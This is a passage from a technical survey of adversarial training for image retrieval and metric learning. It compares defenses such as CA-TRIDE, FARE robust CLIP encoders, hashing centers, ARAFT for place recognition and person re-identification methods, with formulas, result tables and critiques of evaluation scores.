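On VisualPhish, both defended models beat VisualPhishNet, an earlier phishing detector meant to be robust, which had an R@1 of 64.0 on clean screenshots and 42.8 under attack. Panum and colleagues also trained and tested models with the perturbation's total length limited, instead of the change to each pixel. With the contrastive loss, these models kept an R@1 of 26.4 on CUB and 51.6 on SOP.

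The defense reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but the test used one type of attack with few steps and a small budget, so these figures are not comparable with results at 8/255. Even under this mild attack, the contrastive model lost about two thirds of its correct top results on CUB, though only a fifth on SOP. All figures are averages over five random seeds. The clean results have a spread of 0.0 throughout, which suggests that the seeds changed only the attack's starting point and that each network was trained once.

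### Why this training did not collapse

Panum and colleagues report no collapse, and clean R@1 fell by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Several differences from the failed experiments could explain this.

If an attack can shift any embedding by $s$, perturbing the positive alone raises hardness by at most $s$, compared with $4s$ for all three images. The smaller budget and single gradient step also reduce $s$. The learning rate was much lower too, at 0.000001 compared with 0.001 in Zhou and Patel's experiments. Both teams used the Adam optimizer, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. Over about 8,000 updates on CUB, a weight could move by only about 0.008, so the network stayed close to its ImageNet starting point.

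The contrastive loss also discourages collapse. Each image appeared in one pair from the same class and one pair from different classes. In a collapsed network, these pairs have losses of 0 and 1.0, which average 0.5. A network that keeps different classes at least 1.0 apart has a lower average loss as long as the attacked positives are, on average, less than 1.0 from their anchors. The triplet loss discourages collapse less because its margin is 0.2, but the triplet models did not collapse either.

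Perturbing fewer images does not by itself keep clean accuracy high. Tian and colleagues trained one network on perturbed anchors alone and another on perturbed positives and negatives, both with the usual budget of 8/255 and no limit on hardness. Clean R@1 on CUB was 7.8 for the first and 4.4 for the second. The small budget and the low learning rate therefore probably mattered more, but no published experiment separates their effects.

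### Alternating between the anchor and the other images

Tian and colleagues' method, CA-TRIDE (collapse-aware triplet decoupling), perturbs only the positives and negatives in one training batch and only the anchors in the next. They expected the first kind of batch to protect the overall ranking and the second to protect the top results, because attacks on a query change the neighborhood around it. They also point out that most attacks without access to the model perturb only the query, so anchor batches resemble those attacks more closely than batches that perturb all three images.

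ACT had already left the anchor clean, although Tian and colleagues wrongly list it among the methods that perturb all three images. CA-TRIDE adds the alternation and attacks hardness directly instead of pulling the positive and the negative together.

They measured how far the attacks shifted the embeddings during training, relative to the average distance between embeddings. Both kinds of batch produced larger shifts per image than hardness manipulation did, by a factor of up to almost four. But when the alternating attack was not limited, the network collapsed, with a clean R@1 of 0.8.

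### Collapseness

To limit the attack, Tian and colleagues introduced a measure they call collapseness. Like hardness, it subtracts an anchor-negative distance from an anchor-positive distance, but it uses averages over the batch in which close pairs count more:

$$C=\bar d_w(a,p)-\bar d_w(a,n),\qquad \bar d_w(a,p)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d(a_i,p_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

$$w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\big(d(a_i,p_i)-\min_j d(a_j,p_j)\big)\Big).$$

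The anchor-negative average has the same form. The closest pair has a weight of 1, and the weights of the others fall with distance at a rate set by the constant $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, all pairs count equally and collapseness is just the average hardness.

For example, a batch might contain two triplets whose positives are both 0.60 from their anchors and whose negatives are 0.55 and 0.95 away. The average hardness is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, which looks safe. But with $\lambda=10$, the value used for CUB, the distant negative has a weight of only 0.018, so the weighted anchor-negative distance is 0.557 and collapseness is 0.60 − 0.557 = +0.043. Tian and colleagues treat a positive value as a sign that collapse is near.

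For batches with perturbed positives and negatives, the attack minimizes $\max(-C,0)$. This raises the collapseness $C$ to zero, where the gradient vanishes and the attack stops. The rule resembles hardness manipulation with a target of 0, which collapsed completely, but it applies to a weighted average over the batch instead of to every triplet.

The weighting appears to be essential. Tian and colleagues trained one network with collapseness and another with plain hardness, and only the second collapsed. The earlier loss arithmetic may explain this. Once the average hardness reaches zero, a collapsed network has no higher a loss than a useful one. The weighted difference can reach zero while the average hardness is still negative, as in the example, so a useful network can still have a lower loss than a collapsed one. This happens when the distances to negatives vary more than those to positives.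 That is likely here because CA-TRIDE uses semi-hard triplets, in which the anchor-negative distance is the anchor-positive distance plus a varying gap.

Tian and colleagues say that results depend little on $\lambda$, although very large values raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness. This insensitivity cannot extend down to zero, where the measure becomes plain hardness. They set $\lambda$ to 10 on CUB, 9.5 on CARS196 and 2 on SOP, choosing the values that brought clean R@1 closest to that of hardness manipulation.

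The attack is also weaker early in training because the PGD step grows in proportion to the epoch number until it reaches 1/255. With 16 steps, the attack cannot reach the full budget of 8/255 until halfway through the 100 epochs.

### The top-rank terms

The anchor batches have two extra terms that concentrate on the images nearest the anchor. One changes the attack, which minimizes $\max(-C+\Delta,0)$ with

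$$\Delta=e^{\max(C,0)}\big(d(\tilde a,N')-d(\tilde a,a)\big).$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the perturbed anchor, $a$ is the clean one, and $N'$ is the nearer half of the negatives. Lowering $\Delta$ moves the anchor toward those negatives and away from its original position. Tian and colleagues write that the exponential factor switches the term on only as collapseness approaches zero. But in the printed formula the factor is 1 whenever collapseness is negative, so the term acts from the start. The attack also stops when $C$ reaches $\Delta$ rather than zero.

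The other term, part of the training loss, is a second triplet loss on the nearer half of the positives and the nearer half of the negatives. It has a margin of 0.04 and a weight of 0.5.

### The Adversarial Resistance Score

Tian and colleagues evaluated CA-TRIDE with ERS and with their own measure, the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS). They criticized ERS for including TMA, which they consider unsuitable for models trained with Euclidean distance. TMA is the only attack in the set that uses cosine similarity, and its results often differ from those of the other attacks. They also criticized ERS for using only the result after an attack and ignoring the starting point. A candidate may start at percentile 49 or 51, for example, and an R@1 of 15 under attack is a smaller drop from a clean R@1 of 20 than from one of 60.

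The complaint about TMA is weak. For embeddings of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two embeddings, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance always put images in the same order. TMA's results differ from those of the other attacks largely because TMA reveals crowded embeddings, while crowding can improve the other scores. CA-TRIDE's embeddings are crowded. On CUB, TMA reaches a similarity of 0.97, and images of different classes are on average only 0.287 apart, compared with 0.226 for images of the same class. The embedding shift is down to 0.16, but that is still more than half the average distance between classes.

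ARS drops TMA and the embedding shift (ES:D) and averages the other eight results. Each becomes a measure of how far the attack fell short of its goal:

$$\text{ARS}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{goal}-\text{before}}\right).$$

If CA+ moves a candidate from percentile 50 to 15.5 and the target is 0, the score is 31, the same as under ERS. The scores for the other rank attacks also barely change. The main change is to the three attacks meant to reduce R@1 to zero, which are now scored by the share of clean R@1 that remains after the attack.

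### How a relative score can flatter a weak model

Dividing by clean R@1 rewards a model for having little accuracy to lose. Under the greedy top-1 misranking attack on CUB, ACT's R@1 of 14.9 is barely above the undefended network's 14.1. ACT's clean R@1 is only 27.5, however, so its score is 54.2, compared with 23.9 for the undefended network. (Tian and colleagues list the undefended clean R@1 as 58.9. Zhou and Patel give 53.9, and since the two rows otherwise match, 58.9 is probably a misprint. With 53.9 the score would be 26.2.)

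The collapsed model that earned an ERS of 29.7 has a clean R@1 of 0.8, and by chance its R@1 under the three attacks is slightly higher, between 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing these by the clean R@1 gives scores of 125 to 150. With the points it also gets for its nearly random ranking, the model's ARS would be about 77, or about 62 if scores were capped at 100. Both figures are above the 51.6 that CA-TRIDE gets on CUB. Removing the embedding shift fixed one way in which ERS rewarded collapse, but dividing by clean R@1 means that ARS can still reward it.

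Kira and colleagues avoid ratios by deciding before training how much clean accuracy they will give up. They allow a drop of five R@1 points on validation queries and keep the most robust version of the network within that limit. A collapsed model would exceed the limit, and so did every version of the network from their plain adversarial training.

### Results on the three datasets

Tian and colleagues compared CA-TRIDE at 16 PGD steps with ACT and hardness manipulation at 32. Each cell gives clean R@1, ERS and ARS.

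| Dataset | ACT | Hardness manipulation | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 27.5 / 33.9 / 40.3 | 34.9 / 36.0 / 47.2 | 34.9 / 38.6 / 51.6 |
| CARS196 | 43.4 / 38.6 / 41.4 | 60.2 / 46.1 / 52.9 | 60.7 / 47.7 / 57.2 |
| SOP | 47.5 / 50.8 / 54.9 | 46.8 / 61.6 / 77.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 / 81.3 |

Hardness manipulation and CA-TRIDE have nearly the same clean R@1, so the division hardly distorts the comparison between them. CA-TRIDE's ARS is 3.6 to 4.4 points higher. Tian and colleagues claim a lead of 4 to 5 percent on both scores, but the ERS lead is only 0.8 to 2.6 points.

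About 70 percent of the ARS lead on CUB comes from the four attacks on a candidate's rank. R@1 improved less evenly, rising from 17.9 to 21.6 under the embedding-shift attack but falling from 27.3 to 22.6 under greedy top-1 misranking. Tian and colleagues suggest that training against the nearer half of the negatives conflicts with defending against an attack that uses only the nearest one.

In this comparison, CA-TRIDE differs from hardness manipulation in more than the choice of images to perturb. It also uses semi-hard instead of Softhard triplets, a growing step size and fewer epochs. The figures for hardness manipulation match those that Zhou and Patel published, so they probably come from that earlier paper.

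### What each part contributes

Tian and colleagues also trained versions of CA-TRIDE on CUB with parts removed. All of them kept the collapseness limit.

| Version | Clean R@1 | ERS | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor batches only | 34.2 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| Positive-and-negative batches only | 33.8 | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| Alternating, without either top-rank term | 32.7 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Alternating, with the top-rank term in the attack only | 34.6 | 38.4 | 50.6 |
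| Full CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 38.6 | 51.6 |

The two kinds of batch mostly protect against different attacks, as intended. Training on perturbed anchors worked better against all four attacks on the top results, while training on perturbed positives and negatives worked better against three of the four attacks on a candidate's rank. Those three include QA+ (52.2 points to 35.6), even though QA+ perturbs the query.

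Alternation without the top-rank terms scored 39.3, well below hardness manipulation's 47.2 and below either kind of batch alone. The top-rank terms belong only to the anchor batches, so the version with just positives and negatives presumably lacked them too, yet it reached 48.5. Adding plain anchor batches to that version therefore seems to have lowered the score by about nine points. The top-rank term in the attack then raised it by 11.3 points, and the extra training loss added one more. CA-TRIDE's advantage therefore depends on where the attack sends the anchor as well as on larger shifts per image, the original reason for splitting up the triplet.

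## Training against a fixed reference embedding

Hardness targets and the collapseness limit guard against collapse by weakening the attack. Another remedy is to give each image a fixed target, usually its embedding from before adversarial training.

### A target that cannot move

Let $f_0$ be a trained network with frozen weights, and let $f$ be a copy of it that continues to train. For an image $x$, the loss is

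$$L_{\text{ref}}(x)=\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+r)-f_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest from its fixed reference, and the training update then moves the perturbed embedding back toward that reference. Computing the loss requires no labels, triplets or sampler. SES instead measures the shift from the current network's clean embedding, which can also change during training.

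Suppose $f$ collapses, mapping every image to the same point $c$ on the unit sphere. If $m$ is the mean of the reference embeddings, the average loss is $2-2\,c\cdot m$, which is at least $2-2\|m\|$. When the reference embeddings are spread over the sphere, $m$ is close to zero and the loss is close to 2. A network that reproduced the reference embeddings even under attack would have a loss of zero. With the triplet loss, a collapsed network has a loss of only 0.2.

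Collapse can still lower the loss at the start. Attacks shifted the undefended CUB model's embeddings by 1.762 on average, which is 3.1 when squared, so a fresh copy of the model would begin with a higher loss than a collapsed one. But a collapsed network can easily reduce its loss further. For example, if four images have reference embeddings at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a constant network has a loss of 2. If the network learns one feature that survives the attack and separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the other two, it can place each pair halfway between its targets on the circle, which reduces the loss to 0.59. Each further robust distinction lowers the loss again. Under the triplet loss, by contrast, partial separation can give a higher loss than no separation.

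Some crowding is still possible, because when the network can't distinguish two images under attack, the best it can do is place both between their targets.

The loss also limits changes in the ranking. If every embedding, attacked or clean, stays within $t$ of its reference, then, again by the triangle inequality, two candidates can swap places only if their distances from the query in the frozen model differ by at most $4t$. Those distances are fixed, so a network cannot improve this guarantee by crowding its embeddings together.

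### Robust CLIP encoders

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss in *Robust CLIP* and called it FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place matching images and texts close together. Chat systems that accept images, such as LLaVA, use the CLIP image encoder unchanged, so a more robust replacement has to produce nearly the same embeddings or these systems stop working properly.

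An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the image encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with the text embeddings of their class names. Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections. Training on one fixed list of classes can distort the embeddings of everything else, and a loss based on cosine similarity leaves the length of an embedding free to change, although LLaVA depends on it. FARE fixes both the direction and the length. They also prove that, for any text embedding $v$,

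$$\big|\cos(f(x),v)-\cos(f_0(x),v)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|}{\max(\|f(x)\|,\|f_0(x)\|)}.$$

For embeddings of length one, a drift of 0.05 can therefore change a similarity by at most 0.1. The same reasoning holds if $v$ is the stored embedding of a candidate image. In principle, a search service could use the new encoder for its queries without re-encoding its collection.

FARE was trained for two epochs on ImageNet without labels, using ten PGD steps per update and a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA averaged 76.2 across four captioning and question-answering tasks, and an attack at 4/255 reduced this to 1.0. With the 4/255 version of FARE, LLaVA averaged 65.0 without the attack and 26.3 under it, compared with 55.2 and 24.0 with TeCoA.

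### Image retrieval with robust CLIP

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used these encoders to measure image similarity. One test was nearest-neighbor retrieval on the revised Oxford and Paris landmark collections, where the system has to find other photographs of the building in the query. The collections hold about 5,000 and 6,300 images, with 70 queries each. The attack used 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, the same as in training, to move the query's embedding as far as possible from its clean position. The table gives clean mAP, then mAP under attack, on the medium-difficulty version of the task. DINO is an image encoder trained without text, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 are two network designs of similar size.

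| Encoder | Training | Oxford | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | original | 44.7 / 0.9 | 74.6 / 2.4 |
| | FARE | 42.2 / 33.4 | 64.1 / 58.6 |
| | TeCoA | 34.1 / 32.1 | 58.8 / 57.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | original | 47.2 / 1.0 | 74.3 / 2.8 |
| | FARE | 37.0 / 29.2 | 59.7 / 55.9 |
| | TeCoA | 31.6 / 27.9 | 53.1 / 49.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | original | 36.6 / 1.0 | 63.5 / 4.8 |
| | FARE | 33.0 / 30.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |

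FARE kept most of its retrieval accuracy under attack, but it lost between 2.5 and 14.6 points of accuracy on clean inputs, so a fixed reference does not guarantee a small loss. The scores under attack may also overstate FARE's robustness, because the attack optimized almost exactly the objective that FARE trains against and did not use the images in the collection. An attack on the ranking itself could reduce accuracy further. With 70 queries, differences of a point or two mean little.

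TeCoA is a useful comparison for FARE because both methods started from the same encoders and used the same images, budget and number of passes. TeCoA's targets are also fixed, since it doesn't train the text encoder, but it has one target per class instead of one per image. With CLIP encoders, FARE's mAP was higher than TeCoA's by 5.3 to 8.1 points on clean images and by 1.2 to 6.1 points under attack.

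Class targets can do much worse on images unlike those in the listed classes. Croce and colleagues also tested a filter that recognizes pornographic images by finding the nearest neighbor among 1,500 labeled examples. Before any attack, with the ViT-B/16 encoder, original CLIP recognized 92.6 percent of the pornographic images, FARE 94.8 percent and TeCoA only 32.2 percent. Training with ImageNet's class names evidently did not preserve the distinction the filter needs. With ConvNeXt-B the gap was smaller, at 92.2 percent for FARE and 79.0 percent for TeCoA. An attack at 8/255 designed to make the filter classify the images as safe reduced the rate to 75.0 percent for FARE, 70.4 percent for TeCoA and 4.2 percent for original CLIP.

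### Class centers in image hashing

Two defenses for image hashing also train toward class targets, which they compute from the network's own codes. A hashing network converts an image into a short code of $K$ bits, each +1 or −1, and ranks images by the number of bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, look for the code that is closest to the images sharing a label with the training image and farthest from all others. The Hamming distance between codes $b$ and $b'$ is $(K-b\cdot b')/2$, which is a sum over bits, so the best value of each bit can be found separately. When all related images count equally, the result is

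$$b^*=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_i b_i^{(p)}-\frac{1}{N_n}\sum_j b_j^{(n)}\Big),$$

where the sums run over the $N_p$ related and $N_n$ unrelated images. For example, a bit might be +1 in 40 percent of the related images and 20 percent of the unrelated ones. The averages are −0.2 and −0.6, and their difference is +0.4, so the center's bit is +1, although most of the related images have −1. The center describes what sets a class apart, which may not be what its typical image looks like.

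During training, seven PGD steps at 8/255 move an image's code away from its center, and the update moves it back. Training also uses an ordinary hashing loss. The method recomputes the centers from stored codes that it refreshes after every batch, so they are not strictly fixed. Unlike a frozen network, the formula for the centers does not rule out collapse, because if all codes became identical, the two averages it subtracts would cancel and leave no center. It does resist crowding, because the sign function turns even a tiny difference between the averages into a full bit.

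Wang and colleagues tested the defense against six published attacks and then against a stronger one of their own, which takes 100 PGD steps away from the center. The table lists clean mAP followed by mAP under this stronger attack, both for 32-bit codes. The earlier defense, ATRDH, pulls perturbed images toward their clean versions.

| Dataset | Undefended | ATRDH | CgAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 84.0 / 17.0 | 76.7 / 28.0 | 77.1 / 37.9 |
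| NUS-WIDE | 82.2 / 9.9 | 70.4 / 30.8 | 72.1 / 54.4 |
| MS-COCO | 60.5 / 8.9 | 48.0 / 22.6 | 54.1 / 34.2 |

The stronger attack lowered CgAT's mAP by 6 to 12 points more than the most damaging of the published attacks, which had left it at 49.9, 63.0 and 40.4 on the three datasets. CgAT still did better than ATRDH by 10 to 24 points. These figures are not comparable with results on CUB or SOP, because a retrieved image counts as correct if it shares at least one label with the query, and the test images have the same labels as the training images. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether centers protect classes the network has never seen.

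*Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives essentially the same center and calls it the "mainstay code". The two papers share an author. Yuan et al.'s results on undefended networks confirm that centers make good attack targets. On FLICKR-25K with 32-bit codes, moving a query away from its center cut mAP from 82.3 to 14.5, while the best earlier attack cut it to 19.4. The new attack took 100 steps, compared with more than 1,000 for earlier attacks.

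### Anchoring a place-recognition model

Kira and colleagues combined a frozen reference with a ranking loss for place recognition, which robots and cars use to find their position by searching photographs with known locations. They fine-tuned two public models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, both built on DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels. Before fine-tuning, an attack with a budget of 1/255 cut both models' R@1 to 0.2 or less on all four test sets.

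Their method is called anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning, or ARAFT. For a query $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}(x')+\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|^2.$$

The first term is the released models' original metric-learning loss, computed on clean images. The last term is the anchor, taken from FARE, but here PGD attacks the ranking instead of maximizing the anchor term. Each batch contains 20 places with four images each, and one image per place is the query. PGD takes five steps, with a budget of up to 4/255, to move the query away from its hardest positive $p^+$, the most distant image of the same place, and toward the nearest of five close negatives.

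The rank term starts from a smooth version of the hardest positive's rank among those negatives. With $q=f(x')$,

$$\tilde r=1+\sum_{n}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d(q,p^+)-d(q,n)}{0.05}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. A negative that is clearly nearer than the positive adds about 1 to the rank, and one that is clearly farther away adds about 0. The loss is close to zero while $\tilde r$ is below 1.5 and grows by about 0.2 for each further place lost. If the positive is at 0.70 and the negatives are at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, then $\tilde r$ is 2.52 and the rank loss is 0.20. An attacked query 0.5 away from its reference adds 0.25 through the anchor, so the two terms are of similar size.

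As described earlier, the budget increases gradually, a check on neighbor lists stops a collapsing run, and clean R@1 may fall by at most five points. To apply this limit, Kira and colleagues tested the network every three epochs on 2,000 validation queries from Copenhagen and San Francisco. The robust score is the average R@1 under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. For comparison, they trained the same models with plain adversarial training, which has the same attack, schedule and clean loss but uses a simple margin loss on the ranking and no anchor.

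ARAFT reached a robust score of 47.3 on SuperVLAD, where its clean score fell by 4.6 points, and 55.3 on BoQ, where it fell by 4.7. After three epochs, plain adversarial training had lowered the clean scores by 9.5 points on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ. Its best robust scores with a clean-score drop of at most ten points were 21.7 and 28.7, respectively. It overtook ARAFT only after the clean scores had fallen by 14.3 and 13.0 points, and its robust scores peaked at 56.1 and 58.3.

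The test sets were harder. MSLS covers six other cities, Pitts30k consists of street views, and SPED and Nordland add changes of season and lighting. The table gives R@1 for SuperVLAD. The control, "clean fine-tuning", used the same data and schedule but no attacks. The attacks used 100 steps on up to 1,000 queries per dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Clean fine-tuning | Plain adversarial | ARAFT | ARAFT at 2/255 | ARAFT at 4/255 |
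|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLS | 68.9 | 66.1 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Pitts30k | 92.3 | 92.3 | 86.8 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| SPED | 90.0 | 88.1 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 22.4 |
| Nordland | 85.7 | 79.2 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 24.7 | 3.7 |

The loss in clean performance was limited to five points on the validation queries, but it reached 21 points on SPED and 17 on Nordland. Fine-tuning without attacks accounts for 6.5 points of the loss on Nordland but under two on SPED. BoQ showed the same pattern, with clean losses between 2.5 and 23.6 points.

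Under attack, how the two methods compare depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, ARAFT and plain adversarial training had nearly the same average R@1 on SuperVLAD, 46.1 and 46.4. At 4/255, plain training scored higher, with 32.0 against 22.8 for ARAFT. At 8/255, the usual budget on CUB and SOP, between 0.0 and 6.4 percent of queries stayed correct with ARAFT across both models and all four datasets, compared with 0.4 to 31.0 percent with plain training. ARAFT therefore suits an operator who expects very small perturbations and cannot give up much clean accuracy.

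The white-box evaluation seems sound. On MSLS, running the attack with five times as many steps or with three restarts did not change the result, and a very large budget reduced R@1 to zero. However, the attack chooses its five negatives from the clean query's neighbors and never updates them, so an attack that updated them could be somewhat stronger.

### What the anchor contributes

Kira and colleagues also trained versions of the SuperVLAD model with different anchor weights and different positives. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean R@1, then R@1 at 4/255.

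| Anchor weight | Positive | Robust score, validation | MSLS | Nordland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closest | 50.8 | 50.0 / 19.8 | 58.0 / 8.0 |
| 1 | closest | 42.1 | 60.4 / 10.3 | 70.4 / 2.4 |
| 1 | hardest | 47.3 | 59.4 / 14.8 | 68.7 / 3.7 |
| 2 | hardest | 44.3 | 60.4 / 11.8 | 71.0 / 3.4 |

When training used the closest positive, adding the anchor raised clean R@1 by 10.4 points on MSLS and 12.4 on Nordland, but lowered R@1 under attack by 9.5 and 5.6 points respectively. Switching to the hardest positive, the most distant one, recovered about half of the lost robustness on MSLS and lowered clean accuracy by one point. It keeps more queries useful for training, because the closest positive is often already close enough to leave the ranking loss near zero.

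In shorter runs of 12 epochs, an anchor weight of 10 gave a robust score of 30.7, not far below the 35.4 at a weight of 1. So the anchor alone may provide much of the robustness, but Kira and colleagues report no run without the ranking loss. Freezing four or more of the encoder's blocks reduced the score to 0.15 or less. Robustness evidently required changes throughout the network, even though training was meant to preserve its output on clean inputs.

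### Errors in the reference

If training drove the anchor term to zero, the new network would reproduce every reference embedding, including the misplaced ones. The released SuperVLAD model returns the wrong place for 31 percent of MSLS queries. Anchoring such a query to its reference embedding would hold it near the wrong place and make the mistake harder to correct. ARAFT's ranking loss counteracts this whenever the correct image is not ranked first. FARE uses no labels, so it has no way to correct the reference's mistakes. The released models probably make fewer such mistakes on the training images, which they had already learned from, than on the test images.

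A reference embedding can also depend on faint patterns that a small perturbation erases. A network cannot recover these patterns from the attacked image, so it cannot fully match the reference embedding. This could explain why doubling the anchor weight reduced robustness.

Departing from the reference embedding can even improve an encoder. Croce and colleagues tested how often encoders match human judgments of which of two images looks more like a third. The original CLIP with ConvNeXt-B matched them in 87.2 percent of cases, FARE in 90.6 percent, and TeCoA, which has no anchor to the original image embeddings, in 92.3 percent. The researchers suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that people do not notice. But at picking the odd one out of three images, TeCoA scored 48.1 percent, the original 50.7 percent and FARE 51.2 percent. An anchor preserves both useful knowledge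 and mistakes, and which matters more depends on the task.

### The anchor or the stronger starting model

Kira and colleagues contrast their limit of five points with the 15 to 26 points of R@1 that earlier defenses lost on CUB and SOP. ARAFT starts from a much stronger model than the ResNet-18 used in most of those experiments, trains at half the budget and perturbs only the query. Any of these differences could reduce the drop in R@1.

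The comparison with plain adversarial training holds all three constant. On SuperVLAD, plain training lost an average of 22.5 points of clean R@1 over the four test sets and ARAFT lost 12.3, so about ten points of the difference come from the training method. The version without an anchor also lost roughly ten points more than the anchored version, so the anchor is the likely cause. The two CLIP methods, which also share their starting models, provide similar evidence, since the one with targets tied to individual images scored 5 to 8 points of mAP higher.

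A strong starting model is not enough to prevent a large drop in accuracy, since plain training lost 35 points on Nordland from the same start. But it lost only 5.5 points on Pitts30k, where the released model was right for 92 percent of queries, so an easy dataset and a good model can keep the drop small without an anchor. A direct test would fine-tune the undefended ResNet-18 on CUB at 8/255 with its own clean embeddings as targets. None of the defenses discussed for CUB, CARS196 and SOP uses such targets, so it is unknown whether an anchor would help as much on CUB, where the reference itself retrieves the right bird only 54 percent of the time.

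## Adversarial training for person re-identification

Person re-identification networks are usually trained with an identity classifier, often alongside a metric loss. The classifier gives the embeddings a fixed reference, much as class targets do, but it is removed after training. Its removal affects both how attackers can corrupt the ranking and what a defense has to protect.

### Training with a classifier and testing without one

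A search takes a photograph of a pedestrian as its query and ranks a gallery of images from other cameras. Most experiments use two benchmarks, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID (Duke). Market-1501 covers 1,501 people and six cameras. Its 12,936 training images show 750 of the people, and the other 751 appear in the 3,368 queries and 19,732 gallery images. Duke has eight cameras, with 702 people for training and 702 others for testing. The network must recognize people it wasn't trained on and cope with differences in light and color between cameras. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* lists these differences among the main challenges, because a training set contains only part of the variation.

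During training, the classifier assigns each image to one of the known people, and a cross-entropy loss penalizes wrong assignments. Many systems add a triplet loss. The classifier has no labels for the people in new footage, so after training the system keeps only the encoder, the part of the network that computes embeddings.

The classifier probably protects training against collapse, because if all embeddings were identical, it could only guess and its loss would be high. None of the researchers discussed in this section report a collapse, although some trained on the hardest triplets in each batch.

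The classifier is a poor target for an attacker because pushing an image across the boundary between two training identities may leave its distances to other images almost unchanged. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked a ResNet-50 with a budget of 5/255. Attacking the classifier lowered mAP on Market-1501 from 77.5 to 52.9, while attacking the distances directly with the same optimizer lowered it to 0.4.

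Adversarial training may store part of a re-identification model's robustness in the classifier, which is discarded after training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a robust network, froze its encoder and retrained only the classifier on clean images. Accuracy under PGD attack fell from 54.0 to 50.8 percent with ResNet-18 and from 53.1 to 50.2 percent with ResNet-50. They call the drop significant, but the frozen encoders preserved about 94 percent of the robust accuracy, so the classifier seems to hold only a small share of the robustness.

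### Metric-preserving training

Bai and colleagues proposed an early defense, which they call metric-preserving training. It has four steps.

1. Train a network normally.
2. Treat each training image as the query in turn and attack the distances that the network computes. This produces an attacked copy of the training set.
3. Merge the two sets and train a new network on them.
4. Use the new network in place of the original.

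On Market-1501, the defense only slightly reduced the clean accuracy of three networks trained with cross-entropy, by 0.8 to 1.8 points of mAP, but a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss fell from 67.9 to 59.9. Bai and colleagues describe the decrease as generally smaller than 10 percent relative to the original mAP, though the triplet model's decrease was nearly 12 percent.

Adversarial training raised the first ResNet-50's mAP on a gallery of attacked images from 0.4 to 74.1, an apparently almost complete defense. However, Bai and colleagues appear to have computed the attacked gallery on the original network, since the undefended score matches the one in their white-box test. The new network therefore faced perturbations designed for different weights.

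Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out this gap and repeated the test with white-box attacks on the defended network. Its mAP fell from 70.1 to 2.6 under an attack of the kind Bai and colleagues used, and to 0.6 under a stronger one. Bouniot and colleagues perturbed queries instead of gallery images, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 points. The attacked training set is fixed, so a network trained on it can learn to resist those perturbations while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

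### Attacks with one image or many

Bouniot and colleagues describe attacks in terms of guides, the reference embeddings that determine where the attacked embedding moves. The attack moves it away from pushing guides, which come from images of the same person, and toward pulling guides, which come from images of other people. Because an attacker may not have other photographs of the person, Bouniot and colleagues designed one attack that needs no extra images and another that uses as many as are available.

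The Self Metric Attack (SMA) uses the attacked image as its own pushing guide. It is the embedding-shift attack, started from a copy of the image with random noise added.

The Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) first finds the person whose average embedding is farthest from the query. It then maximizes

$$\sum_{x\in P} d(\tilde q,x)-\sum_{x\in N} d(\tilde q,x),$$

where $\tilde q$ is the altered query, $P$ contains the available images of the same person and $N$ those of the farthest person. The second sum gives the attack a useful direction. SMA can move a query into an empty part of the embedding space, where the right person may still be the nearest. Moving toward the farthest person takes the query past many others on the way. In tests on Market-1501, the farthest person was always a better target than a random one. Pulling worked better than pushing only at budgets of 5/255 or more, and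 the combination was better than either alone.

With a budget of 5/255 and 15 steps, SMA reduced the mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 76.0 to 2.3, and FNA reduced it to 0.5. FNA took 310 seconds for all 3,368 queries on one graphics card, compared with 250 for SMA.

### Attacking the current network during training

Bouniot and colleagues' own defense, Guide-sampling Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), differs from the Madry defense only in its attack. For each batch, GOAT samples guides from the training set, because a random batch may contain only one image of a person. It then attacks the images using the current weights and updates the network on the attacked images.

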